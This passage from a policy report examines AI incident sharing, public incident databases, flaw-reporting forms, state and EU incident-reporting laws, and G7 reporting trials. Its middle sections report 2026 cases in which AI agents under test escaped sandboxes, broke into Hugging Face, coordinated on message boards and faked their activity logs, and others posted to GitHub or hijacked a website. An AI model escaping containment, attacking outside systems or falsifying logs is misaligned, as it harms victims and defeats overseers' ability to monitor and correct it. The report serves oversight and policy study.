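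The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six countries and ten companies. The Dutch government's version, dated a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the company Sakana AI. According to Canada's page, the declaration remains open to new endorsements, but this doesn't explain the omission.

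Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Paris Call, but the other three members of the Forum, Amazon, Google and Meta, appear on neither list. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States and China did not sign either, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power. Mistral, Cohere, Hugging Face and other companies outside the Forum also signed. An alert system based on the Call would reach some of the developers that the Forum's agreement excludes, but miss half of the companies that signed that agreement.

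### A small circle or a wider one

In its May 2026 brief, the Forum defends its narrow scope by arguing that a well-defined list of risks brings together the teams who work on them and gives them information they can use. A vague mandate can overwhelm people with irrelevant reports and still fail to warn the person who needs to know, because nobody has the job of receiving warnings. The Forum therefore advises anyone designing a sharing scheme to settle its purpose first, then decide who needs which information and how to keep people taking part.

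The Forum also advises keeping this sharing separate from legal reporting, so that a warning to a competitor doesn't automatically create a duty to notify a regulator. Where the law requires a report, the Forum wants deadlines that leave time for proper analysis and an authority with enough staff to act on the reports.

Information is also easier to keep secret when fewer companies have it. If each company receiving a jailbreak had a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with five recipients and 26% with fifteen. The 2% is invented and real leaks may not be independent, but adding members clearly increases the risk when the information itself is dangerous.

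This argument is strongest for the most dangerous details. A smaller developer may not need the exact prompt that defeated a rival's safeguards, but could still benefit from a description of the weakness, a test for it or a recommended fix. Excluding smaller companies altogether helps attackers, who can choose whichever model has the weakest protection.

Membership does not guarantee strong safeguards either. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, tested four models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It broke the safeguards of one from Google, a Forum member, and one from xAI, which isn't a member, for under $300 each. This doesn't show that sharing failed, because Google may have received useful information and not acted on it, but it is a reason to want evidence beyond the Forum's assurance that sharing works.

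The Forum could answer much of this objection without revealing any jailbreaks. It could publish yearly totals for each category, the number of members that contributed and the proportion of warnings that led to a fix. Its new rating scale would make the totals more informative, since ten severe jailbreaks matter more than a thousand trivial ones. With only six members, some figures might expose a particular company, but the Forum could publish those later or let an independent auditor check them in confidence.

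## Public incident databases and flaw reports

Anyone can search the main public collections of AI incidents, unlike the warnings that members of the Frontier Model Forum send each other. But AI companies contribute little to these collections, and most entries are based on news stories.

### The main collections

McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, recalls starting work in late 2018 on what became the AI Incident Database, because companies had no shared record of AI failures and kept making the same mistakes. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, now runs the database. Editors collect news stories, official notices and public submissions about alleged harms or near harms involving AI, and give each event a number. By mid-November 2026, the numbering had reached 1828.

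Independent researchers built the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository, which also takes submissions from the public. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that the repository's definition of an incident covers events that become public and cause, or could cause, harm. A failure that a company keeps secret therefore doesn't qualify.

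The OECD's monitor is much larger because it relies on software. It takes news articles from a service called Event Registry, and an AI model writes the summaries and the reasons for counting each event as an incident or a hazard. In November 2026, the OECD listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards, some 1,300 more than in mid-September. That is ten times the AI Incident Database's total, but the monitor's threshold for inclusion can be low. One entry is a warning by China's minister of state security about AI and national security. In another, the model described an account as unverified and anonymous but still labelled it an incident because the account linked an AI system to job losses.

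The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses language models to sort the AI Incident Database's entries by cause, type of risk, severity of harm and risk level under the EU AI Act. It doesn't collect incidents itself.

Even experts find incidents difficult to classify. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers separately classified ten incidents. Their agreement scores were 0.31 on severity and 0.56 on the AI Act's risk levels, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The reviewers then settled their differences, and MIT compared eight language models with the agreed answers. On the AI Act levels, four models did worse than chance. After MIT clarified its instructions, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched the agreed answers on every classification at least as closely as the two reviewers had matched each other. But MIT developed the clarifications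 using the same ten incidents, so it still has to test them on new ones.

### Counts without rates or causes

To calculate how often AI systems fail, a researcher needs the number of failures and the number of times the systems could have failed. Incident databases include only some of the failures and don't provide the second number. Between May and July 2026, for example, the AI Incident Database added at least six entries about Waymo's robotaxis and two about Zoox's. To compare the safety of the two companies' cars, a researcher would also need to know how far they drove.

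The number of entries also depends on what the editors look for. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes how reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election led him to search local coverage and work backwards. As a result, 14 of the 25 new entries on political influence operations concern Kosovo. His search preserved cases that the international press had mostly ignored, but Kosovo's share of these entries doesn't measure its share of AI propaganda worldwide.

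Growth over time is just as hard to interpret. The database added 148 incident numbers in those three months, up from 101 between August and October 2025, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* for autumn 2025. Some new entries concern events from years earlier, so totals for past years keep changing, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025). The OECD measures incidents as a share of all AI news and finds that this share has fallen. This could mean that AI has become safer, or that journalists are writing more about other AI topics, such as companies' profits.

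Press accounts rarely explain why a system failed. In November 2026, a self-driving bus hit a stone wall during a trial in Toyooka, Japan. The database's entry reproduces a careful notice from the city, which gives the time of the accident, the number of passengers and the fact that the bus had swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle, but lists the cause as unknown. By contrast, *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes aviation's public databases as based on extensive investigations by specialist teams.

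Even a first-hand account can lack the details an engineer needs. AI agents run by a safety-testing firm tried to exploit weaknesses in the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. Epoch published a report on the incident but did not name the models because it hadn't verified which ones were involved.

### Why companies stay out

McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would contribute their own records, but after eight years they have mostly not done so. He blames liability law. Someone who sues a company over a product has to show harm, and an honest internal account of what went wrong could become evidence. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial about social media addiction, and about two thousand similar lawsuits were pending.

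Companies keep related records, such as complaints and bug reports, without calling them incidents. McGregor advises them to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements in a way that doesn't increase liability. This could make a company's products safer, but it wouldn't give outsiders new data. He advises governments to begin with security incidents, where they have decades of experience and face less political resistance.

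Developers also depend on other people to find their failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

### What is wrong with the reporting forms

Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI, their common form for reporting flaws, after comparing 12 existing reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. They identified five problems from this comparison and the advice of their 49 experts.

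Many researchers don't know where to report a flaw. Some who specialise in finding flaws in AI had never heard of OpenAI's or Anthropic's channels. Researchers also often can't tell what will happen to a report or whether they can remain anonymous. Only three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports.

Researchers have to work out which flaws each reporting system accepts. For example, Google defines four categories of prompt attack, but its vulnerability programme covers only three. The systems also classify flaws and harms differently, so a category in one may have no equivalent in another.

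The amount of information they collect varies even more, as this selection shows.

| Form | Required fields | Total fields |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security form | 4 | 7 |
| Anthropic's security form | 5 | 9–20 |
| AIAAIC | 9 | 10 |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 |
| OECD framework | 7 | 29 |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | 18–20 | 28–45 |
| MITRE | 15 | 53 |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 |

The fourth problem is that recipients rarely pass reports on. Eight of the 12 systems have some process for doing so, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors. Recipients also want to know whether a flaw is public or soon will be, so that they can decide what to fix first. Only Google's form and the security centre CERT's collect this information.

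Finally, some evidence is illegal to possess. A researcher who reports that an image model produces child sexual abuse material could commit a crime by attaching the image. Of the 12 systems surveyed, only the AI Incident Database's offered guidance about this.

### One report, several recipients

A researcher who finds a prompt that defeats the safeguards of three companies' models can report it on FLARE-AI. She first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the system blocks the report and directs her to the proper authorities. Otherwise, her first two answers determine which questions come next.

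She then names the three models and describes the flaw. FLARE-AI suggests sending the report to the models' developers and to suitable security agencies and databases, and she chooses which ones to include. It sends them the report in a machine-readable format, by email or directly to their computer systems. It doesn't keep a copy, so attackers can't steal a central collection of unfixed flaws.

AI developers helped to shape the form but were a minority of those consulted. Nine of the 49 experts came from developers, compared with 14 from universities. One of the four lead authors worked at Hugging Face, and the full author list includes someone from Google. Developers asked for reports that could go straight to the right internal team, such as security or privacy. They also asked for the reporter's country, which they need for some legal duties. The final design meets both requests.

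Organisations have promised to receive reports made with the form, but the paper gives no usage figures and leaves the form's effect on reporting rates and response times to future research. The form also doesn't replace legal reporting, because it doesn't produce submissions in the formats that regulators use.

### Agreeing on the fields

The OECD has tried to make incident reports compatible by specifying what they should contain. Its *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* offers countries a common approach while letting them decide how to respond to incidents. The framework draws on the OECD's AI classification system, its incident monitor, the AI Incident Database and an international collection of product recalls. The OECD identified 88 possible criteria and cut them to 29, of which seven are mandatory. Longpre and colleagues report that some countries, including the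 Netherlands, use the framework to share information internally.

Sidhu and colleagues compare the OECD's approach to incident reporting with the European Commission's draft forms and a proposal from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. To identify the system involved, the Commission wants product details such as a serial number and software version, while CSET wants technical documents such as model cards. The OECD puts more weight on how people were using the system and how independently it operated.

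The Commission and the OECD also treat causes differently. The Commission accepts a likely cause at first and expects a definite one in the final report. The OECD provides detailed categories of cause from the start, including misuse, human error and overreliance on the system. These approaches suit different purposes, because a regulator can decide whether to investigate before the cause is confirmed, while a researcher looking for patterns across hundreds of incidents needs causes recorded in a standard form.

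Sidhu and colleagues also wrote their own template. A hypothetical mistake by a town library's chatbot illustrates how it differs from FLARE-AI. The chatbot tells people the library is open on a holiday Monday, and about ten people walk there and find it closed. A librarian notices the mistake on Tuesday, and the supplier corrects it on Thursday. The librarian reports it on both forms but doesn't know which version of the model the chatbot uses.

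| Information | FLARE-AI | Sidhu and colleagues' template |
|---|---|---|
| Type of event | A hazard, unless she considers a wasted walk to be harm | An incident |
| Dates | One required timestamp | Start on Monday, detection on Tuesday, end on Thursday |
| Model version | She can choose "unknown" | Required, with no "unknown" option |
| Seriousness | Separate ratings for harm to individuals and to society | An estimate of the number of people affected, but no rating |
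| Cause | Optional | Required, though she can choose "unknown" |

Anyone who combined the two databases could count the same event twice, once as a hazard and once as an incident. Software can translate one form's labels into the other's, but it can't supply a detection date that nobody recorded or derive a severity rating from ten wasted walks. The librarian might also abandon the second form when she reached the field for the model version.

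### MITRE's confidential channel

MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, runs an incident-sharing scheme for organisations that don't want to publish what happened. It accepts reports about any company's AI and focuses on attacks. MITRE's form is the longest in Longpre and colleagues' survey, according to which the scheme has a process for sharing reports with others but none for publishing them. It doesn't accept anonymous reports, so an organisation has to trust MITRE with its name.

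Confidentiality makes the scheme less risky for companies but hard to evaluate. Longpre and colleagues describe the form but do not report how many organisations have used it or what recipients did with the reports. MITRE was among the organisations that advised on FLARE-AI, which could bring MITRE reports from people who would not complete a 53-field form.

### From databases to standards

These databases have influenced standards most clearly through reporting forms. McGregor writes that the OECD built its framework partly on the AI Incident Database's work, and that the framework then led to work on incident standards at ETSI and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). NIST slides confirm the framework's role at ISO, describing how drafters turned it into a draft of ISO/IEC 25870, which specifies a "minimally sufficient set of data elements" for describing an AI incident.

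The standard is still some way from publication, as ISO's *Data elements for reporting AI system incidents* lists it as under development, with a draft from the working group. ISO registered the project on 7 July 2025, according to the page of the same title from ISS, Serbia's standards body. The scope in BSI's *Common reporting framework for AI incidents* covers incidents "that have occurred", so it may exclude near misses, which the AI Incident Database collects.

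Drafters have therefore used the databases mainly to decide how people should describe a failure. The entries are much less useful for writing a clause on how to prevent one, because that requires knowing the cause.

ETSI moved faster and published two specifications in March 2026. Its *AI Common Incident Expression (AICIE) Global Framework* (2026) sets out the general approach, and its *AI Common Incident Expression (AICIE) Common Container* (2026) covers a common container for reports. Both belong to ETSI's work on securing AI, whereas the ISO draft follows standards on risk management. McGregor warns that security specialists and the wider safety community need different things from an incident report, and forcing either group to use the other's methods slows adoption. Unless the two organisations keep their fields compatible, companies could end up with two official standards and the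 same problem as the librarian.

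## Legal duties to report incidents and the AI break-ins of 2026

Incident databases depend on volunteers and journalists, but a few governments now require AI developers to report certain failures. Such laws already apply in California and the EU, and will apply in New York and Illinois from 1 January 2027. The first serious test came in the summer of 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into the company Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them. California officials concluded that state law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in.

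### Who has to report what

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident". In AGORA's copy of the law, the term covers four kinds of event:

1. Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
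4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens during a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

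The same four categories appear in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The states differ mainly in how fast developers must report and to whom. *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) sets out both for New York. In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act creates the duty to report, and the code of practice sets deadlines for companies that have signed its safety chapter.

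| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Who must report | Developers of models that take more than 10²⁶ operations to train | Same as California | Same as California | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
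| What they must report | The four kinds of critical safety incident | Same as California | Same as California | Deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Who receives the report | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
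| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Act: "without undue delay". Code: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other harm |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same as California | Same as California | No separate deadline |

The 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois start once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. If engineers find strong evidence on a Monday and the company's lawyers confirm it on Friday, the 72 hours run from Monday, so a slow internal review doesn't give the company more time. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, a date that is easier to dispute.

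In all three states, the developer need only give the date, explain why the event qualifies and describe it briefly, and can add information later. Members of the public can report too, in California through a confidential portal (Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). Like California, New York and Illinois will keep these reports out of public records and produce anonymised summaries instead, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029.

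The EU has a lower reporting threshold for events in which nobody is hurt. Serious property damage qualifies, with no billion-dollar minimum, and the cybersecurity breaches covered by the code include cyberattacks. After their first report, signatories must also send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, found and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help. On 16 July 2026 it published an account of the attack, which involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI took several more days to connect the attack to its own testing. A background paper from the California State Assembly dates OpenAI's statement to 21 July.

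An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities. OpenAI also notified EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a brief from the AI policy research non-profit GovAI. It isn't clear whether this was a formal report under the AI Act or a voluntary notice.

In early August, OpenAI staff told a security conference in Las Vegas that the models had collaborated through message boards, as Fortune (2026) reported. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published the results of an outside investigation in late August. About 1,200 agents had found a message board and 700 had joined the attack, according to Mission Local. The agents had also faked parts of their activity logs.

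OpenAI restricted METR and Redwood's investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but not of why the company didn't stop them earlier.

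California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced his own investigation. It could go further, because an attorney general can demand evidence and doesn't need the company's invitation. Members of Congress have asked OpenAI for key records, with little success.

### Other cases

*OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar events within days of OpenAI's statement. Anthropic had disclosed four break-ins by 9 September and published a review of them, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). British government testers reported a separate case involving one of Anthropic's models. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google had confirmed break-ins by its Gemini models during tests.

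The day before its statement on Hugging Face, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused a different unreleased model, which had left its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. In September, Reuters linked the company to a May incident in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. Nobody had publicly disclosed that incident for about four months.

GovAI observes that the public learned of the 2026 incidents from AI companies, the companies they had breached, government testers and independent researchers. Mandatory reports played no visible part. Companies may still have filed some, since the states keep such reports confidential, but California officials have confirmed that the best-known case didn't require one.

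### Why the case fell below California's threshold

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents.

Three of the four categories do not appear to cover the attack. Those for stolen weights and loss of control require a death or injury, and nobody has reported any. There is also no sign of the 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage that would make the attack a catastrophe under the law.

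It is less clear whether the case fits the fourth category, deception. Agents that fake their activity logs seem to be deceiving the people who monitor them. The law excludes only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. KQED reads the exclusion too broadly when it writes that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation.

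The decision then depends on whether the episode demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". An official could reasonably say it did not, because the agents were only trying to get the answers to a test, though a critic could reply that agents able to attack another company without being told to might do far more damage next time. Neither of the official statements Mission Local quotes addresses this category, and Snow gave his before METR and Redwood published their report.

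The gap for events without injuries was partly deliberate. Late in the passage of SB 53, lawmakers narrowed certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to an analysis for the California Legislature. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry, but that alone doesn't show who asked for the narrower definition.

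New York made a similar choice. The first version of its law, on the New York State Senate's website, covered certain incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if nobody had been hurt. The governor signed that version in December 2025 after negotiating an amendment, which she signed in March 2026 (the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amended law uses California's definition.

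Illinois adopted the same definition in a law that its governor signed on 6 July 2026, ten days before Hugging Face published its account (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). New York and Illinois set shorter reporting deadlines than California. But if the break-in happened again in 2027, and officials in both states read the definition as California's did, OpenAI wouldn't have to report it in any of the three states.

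State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the case. SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits, which SB 53 doesn't. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". By January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of frontier models and developers, which determine who the law covers, but it doesn't have to review the definition of an incident.

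In the EU, the case looks closer to reportable, because the code names cyberattacks. But Article 2 of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, unless the testing is in real-world conditions. At least one of OpenAI's models was unreleased, and the company had meant to test it in isolation. Lawyers can therefore dispute whether the exemption still applied once the agents reached a real company.

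### What has followed

On 21 August, OpenAI became the first major AI developer to ask California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. Constantin reports that OpenAI wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents. The company would define these as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI is also rewriting its safety rules because of the breakout.

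OpenAI's definition would cover the Hugging Face break-in. Because the definition includes the word "could", it might also cover some near misses, such as an attack that the target's defences stopped. But it seems to leave out a model that escapes and posts to GitHub without accessing anyone's confidential information, and a model that deceives only its own developer. It would therefore add a category to California's list but couldn't replace the list.

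OpenAI has less to lose from this change than it would have had in June, because the public already knows about its worst incident. A duty to report would mostly reveal new information about its competitors. That is a reason to check the proposed wording for gaps that suit OpenAI, but not to dismiss the proposal.

In early September, lawmakers from California, New York and Illinois, including Wiener, called on leading AI companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact (KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026)). The White House accord that six companies signed later that month is voluntary.

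The leaders of President Trump's AI task force then warned companies in October that "delayed notification" and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Trump's AI task force starts work*). Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, which would probably fall outside all three states' definitions.

Emil Michael, a senior defence official and vice chair of the task force, will build a system to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and had 120 days from then, until mid-February 2027, to settle the government's approach. It did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

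Until the system exists, companies have to guess what counts as a delay and what to report. Users get around models' safeguards all the time, so a system that collected every jailbreak would receive far more reports than one limited to break-ins.

The European Commission may look into the cases more formally. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. The Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models on 2 August, after the Hugging Face attack but before some of the later disclosures. An investigation could clarify whether the research exemption covers a test that goes wrong.

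### GovAI's proposals

GovAI's brief, which Zaheed Kara wrote, recommends seven changes to reporting rules in the EU and American states:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace AI agents to whoever is responsible for them.
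5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours that encourage early and candid reports.
7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

Of these, the Hugging Face case most directly supports independent investigations, because OpenAI decided which dates and questions the outside researchers could examine. A legal duty could give that decision to someone else. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, but these check whether a company meets the law's requirements on safety frameworks and disclosure, and don't investigate particular incidents.

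Tracing agents would also have helped, since Hugging Face had to respond to the attack before OpenAI had recognised its own models' part in it. A company can't warn a victim if it doesn't know that its agents are involved, and its legal deadline for reporting doesn't start until it knows. Preserving data matters too, because if agents can alter their logs, investigators need copies that the agents can't reach. SB 53 requires companies to keep unredacted versions of their publications for five years, but this requirement doesn't cover incident records.

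State law already covers part of the second recommendation. California's reporting form must record whether an incident involved internal use, so lawmakers clearly expected such reports. The requirement for injury or catastrophic risk was the main reason OpenAI's case was excluded, so including tests without changing that requirement would achieve little.

The safe harbour would address a weakness in the existing protections. Confidentiality keeps a report from the press and competitors, but not necessarily from government lawyers. In Illinois, a developer must send its report to the Attorney General, who can sue companies. A developer might therefore disclose as little about the event as the law permits. Since GovAI proposes a pilot, a state could test whether protection leads to fuller reports before making the safe harbour permanent.

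### The Carnegie report

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives more general advice on carrying out laws like SB 53. It supports the law's basic arrangement, in which companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the companies' claims.

They want California to strengthen the organisations that evaluate AI models and to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also advise officials to decide early how to triage incident information, or sort it by urgency. An office with good triage could deal with an agent inside a hospital's network before a failed attack on a test server. This would ease overload, though the office would still need staff who could tell the two apart from a short description.

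The Carnegie report and GovAI's brief both conclude that governments need more information than they now get. The two are not fully independent, because two members of the Carnegie writing group work at GovAI. A third member has since moved to the California office that receives incident reports, and a fourth has joined Anthropic.

### The dispute over near misses

GovAI wants the law to cover near misses, while the Frontier Model Forum thinks voluntary channels generally suit them better. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* counts near misses as incidents and lists several uses for the information, including discovering new risks, checking whether safeguards work and estimating risks for insurers. All of these are easier with more cases, and near misses provide more cases without waiting for disasters.

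Besides overload and a loss of voluntary sharing, the Frontier Model Forum worries that companies will interpret a vague definition differently, which makes their reports hard to compare. The term "near miss" could cause this problem. If an agent tries 50 passwords and a firewall blocks it, one company might count 50 near misses, another might count one, and a third might count none because the firewall worked.

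The Forum's request for time to analyse an incident before reporting it is less persuasive when applied to the state laws, which require a short description and allow corrections. A company can report within 72 hours that its agents entered somebody's servers, even if it doesn't know why they did so.

The Hugging Face break-in doesn't settle the dispute over near misses, because the agents got in. The Forum itself asks for definitions with concrete thresholds or categories of harm, and "an AI model gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems" would be one such category. California could add it without deciding what to do about failed attacks. The case for adding it is strong, given how many companies have now disclosed such break-ins.

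When OpenAI noticed irregular activity in May, before the attack on Hugging Face became public, the Forum's agreement already allowed it to warn the other members. If it did, and they checked their own test environments as a result, that would be good evidence that voluntary channels work. If they first learned of the danger from Hugging Face's account on 16 July, that would be good evidence that companies need to be required to report. The Forum could show which happened by publishing the dates of its members' warnings without revealing their contents.

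Other evidence would have to come from a trial. A state could require near-miss reports for six months, but only for attempts by AI agents to enter outside systems. It could count how many reports led to a warning or a fix, and how many hours officials and companies spent on the rest. If 40 out of 200 reports revealed a weakness that other developers shared, the duty would probably be worth keeping, whereas only one such report would support the Forum's concern about noise.

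The trial would also need to test the Forum's claim that mandatory reporting discourages sharing. An auditor could compare how much useful information members exchanged before and during the six months. A fall would support the Forum's claim, although companies that dislike the duty might also share less while they know an auditor is measuring it. The auditor should therefore also check whether developers' testing changed, because fewer reports would be a bad sign if companies had stopped looking for problems.

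A state could combine the two approaches by requiring near-miss reports but protecting companies that file them promptly. Aviation's best-known near-miss system relies on voluntary reports with legal protection, so it offers only partial support for this combination.

### What remains unreported

California's law did not require OpenAI to report an attack on another company by agents outside its control. This case is enough to prove that the law has a gap, but even a long list of cases can't show how many similar events go unreported.

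In July 2026, KQED noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed containment failures, and warned that the others' silence didn't show they had had none. Meta and Google then disclosed cases of their own. Anyone who had ranked the companies' safety by their disclosures in July would have favored companies whose incidents were not yet public.

The first official figures may be hard to interpret. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. If the state's first summary contains no incidents, readers won't know whether companies had none, had only events below the threshold, or failed to report.

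Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries using public information and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

An auditor with access to companies' logs could estimate how many incidents go unreported. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies have reported 30 unauthorised escapes by AI agents. The auditor searches a random sample of their logs and finds 40 escapes, 12 of which the companies had reported. That suggests companies report about 30% of escapes, so the true total would be around 100. The estimate would be too low if unreported escapes also leave fewer traces, which is a real possibility when agents can falsify their logs.

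## Trials of common reporting forms and compliance rules

Governments have tested AI rules on volunteers before, so a trial of near-miss reporting would have precedents. The G7 countries tried out a questionnaire on how organisations manage AI risks, and the European Commission tried out a checklist for trustworthy AI. Spain had companies apply the AI Act's high-risk rules to real products before those rules became binding. The G7 trial left the best public record, because the organisations that now use the questionnaire publish their answers.

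### The Hiroshima questionnaire and its pilot

In 2023, the G7 governments agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP). They later asked the OECD to find a way to monitor who follows the code, and the OECD drafted a questionnaire. *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) lists 17 organisations that helped shape the questionnaire, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. SaferAI, which scores companies' safety frameworks, also contributed.

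Twenty organisations from ten countries tested the draft reporting framework between 19 July and 6 September 2024, according to the G7 Italian Presidency's *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (2024). The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* gives the starting date as 9 July. Participants included large technology companies, start-ups, universities and firms that audit AI. None came from France or Italy, although both are G7 members and Italy held the presidency that year. The G7 kept the answers confidential to encourage candour, so outsiders know what changes participants wanted but not how well they could answer the questions.

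The OECD launched the questionnaire in February 2025. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviews the first 24 public reports, and *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a post on the OECD's website, summarises what participants thought of the first round. The table compares these findings with the requests from the pilot.

| Request in the 2024 pilot | Organisations asking (of 20) | What happened in the first public round |
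|---|---|---|
| Merge repetitive questions | 14 | The form had 39 questions, and about a third of reports answered some of them by pointing to earlier answers |
| Allow bullet points and hyperlinks | 13 | A third of reports made extensive use of links |
| Give clearer instructions, with word limits and examples | 12 | There was no page limit, and reports ran from 9 to 60 pages |
| Explain key terms, such as "significant incidents" | 9 | Participants still wanted a shared glossary |
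| Align the form with other voluntary schemes | 6 | Participants still wanted closer alignment |
| Explain how the OECD would use and share the answers | 6 | The OECD published them in full, but the intended readers remained unclear |

The pilot therefore identified most of the form's problems, but many of them remained after the launch. Allowing hyperlinks, a popular request, may have made the reports less useful. Links save the writer time, but Bogen and colleagues point out that the linked pages can change or disappear, which makes it harder to compare organisations or follow one over time. The pilot's feedback came from people filling in the form, whereas readers might have asked for the opposite. The trial of the FLARE-AI form found a similar conflict between people who send reports and people who receive them.

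### What the first reports contain

By the end of 2025, 25 organisations had published a report. Of the 24 that Bogen and colleagues reviewed, nine came from Japan and seven from the United States. Eighteen had at least 250 employees, and three had fewer than ten. Participants included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea.

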